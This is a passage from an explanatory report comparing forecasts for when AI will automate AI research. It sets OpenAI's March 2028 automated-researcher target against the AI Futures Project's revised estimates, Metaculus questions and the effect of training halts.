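Three months later, Lifland and colleagues thought that date was probably too late. They estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They then forecast the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's own figures for how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027. Their full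 model, restricted to runs that matched the estimated speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Of the main methods, only the one based on employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave a date later than OpenAI's, in mid-2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 (target) |
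| Kokotajlo, spring 2026 | Automated Coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median of mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Even odds before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | The same | Likely in 2027 |
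| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Full RSI | No exact threshold | Possibly within a year |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | AGI | Depends on the question | Median of February 2033 |

The Metaculus date is weak evidence against March 2028. It comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August forecast, and the reader didn't say which Metaculus question it referred to. The best-known one requires a single system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay it for years after AI had automated computer-based research. The date was also forecast before METR's report.

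Metaculus has another question much closer to OpenAI's goal, on when the company will report that a model has reached the self-improvement thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A play-money copy on Manifold, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, had too few traders for its odds to mean much. The question's criteria are clearer than those for the researcher goal, but the outcome still depends on what OpenAI reports about itself.

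The AI Futures Project's forecast moved from one side of March 2028 to the other in under three months, though the same people were using largely the same model. That is a reason not to put much confidence in any of these dates. The forecasters also named METR's report, not OpenAI's intern, as the biggest single influence on them. Their model had given a speed-up as large as 1.7 very little chance, so METR's estimate led to a large revision, whereas an intern that arrived on schedule would have surprised few forecasters. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, so the revision could prove too large.

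A Superhuman AI Researcher would be at least as capable as the system OpenAI described in September. If a company builds one in 2027, OpenAI should be able to meet its goal by March 2028, provided it is not far behind that company. But the AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown would leave OpenAI less time before its fixed deadline. If halts keep taking up 18 percent of training time, as they have since July, work that would take 12 months at full speed will take nearly 15, so a system otherwise due in November 2027 would arrive in late January 2028.
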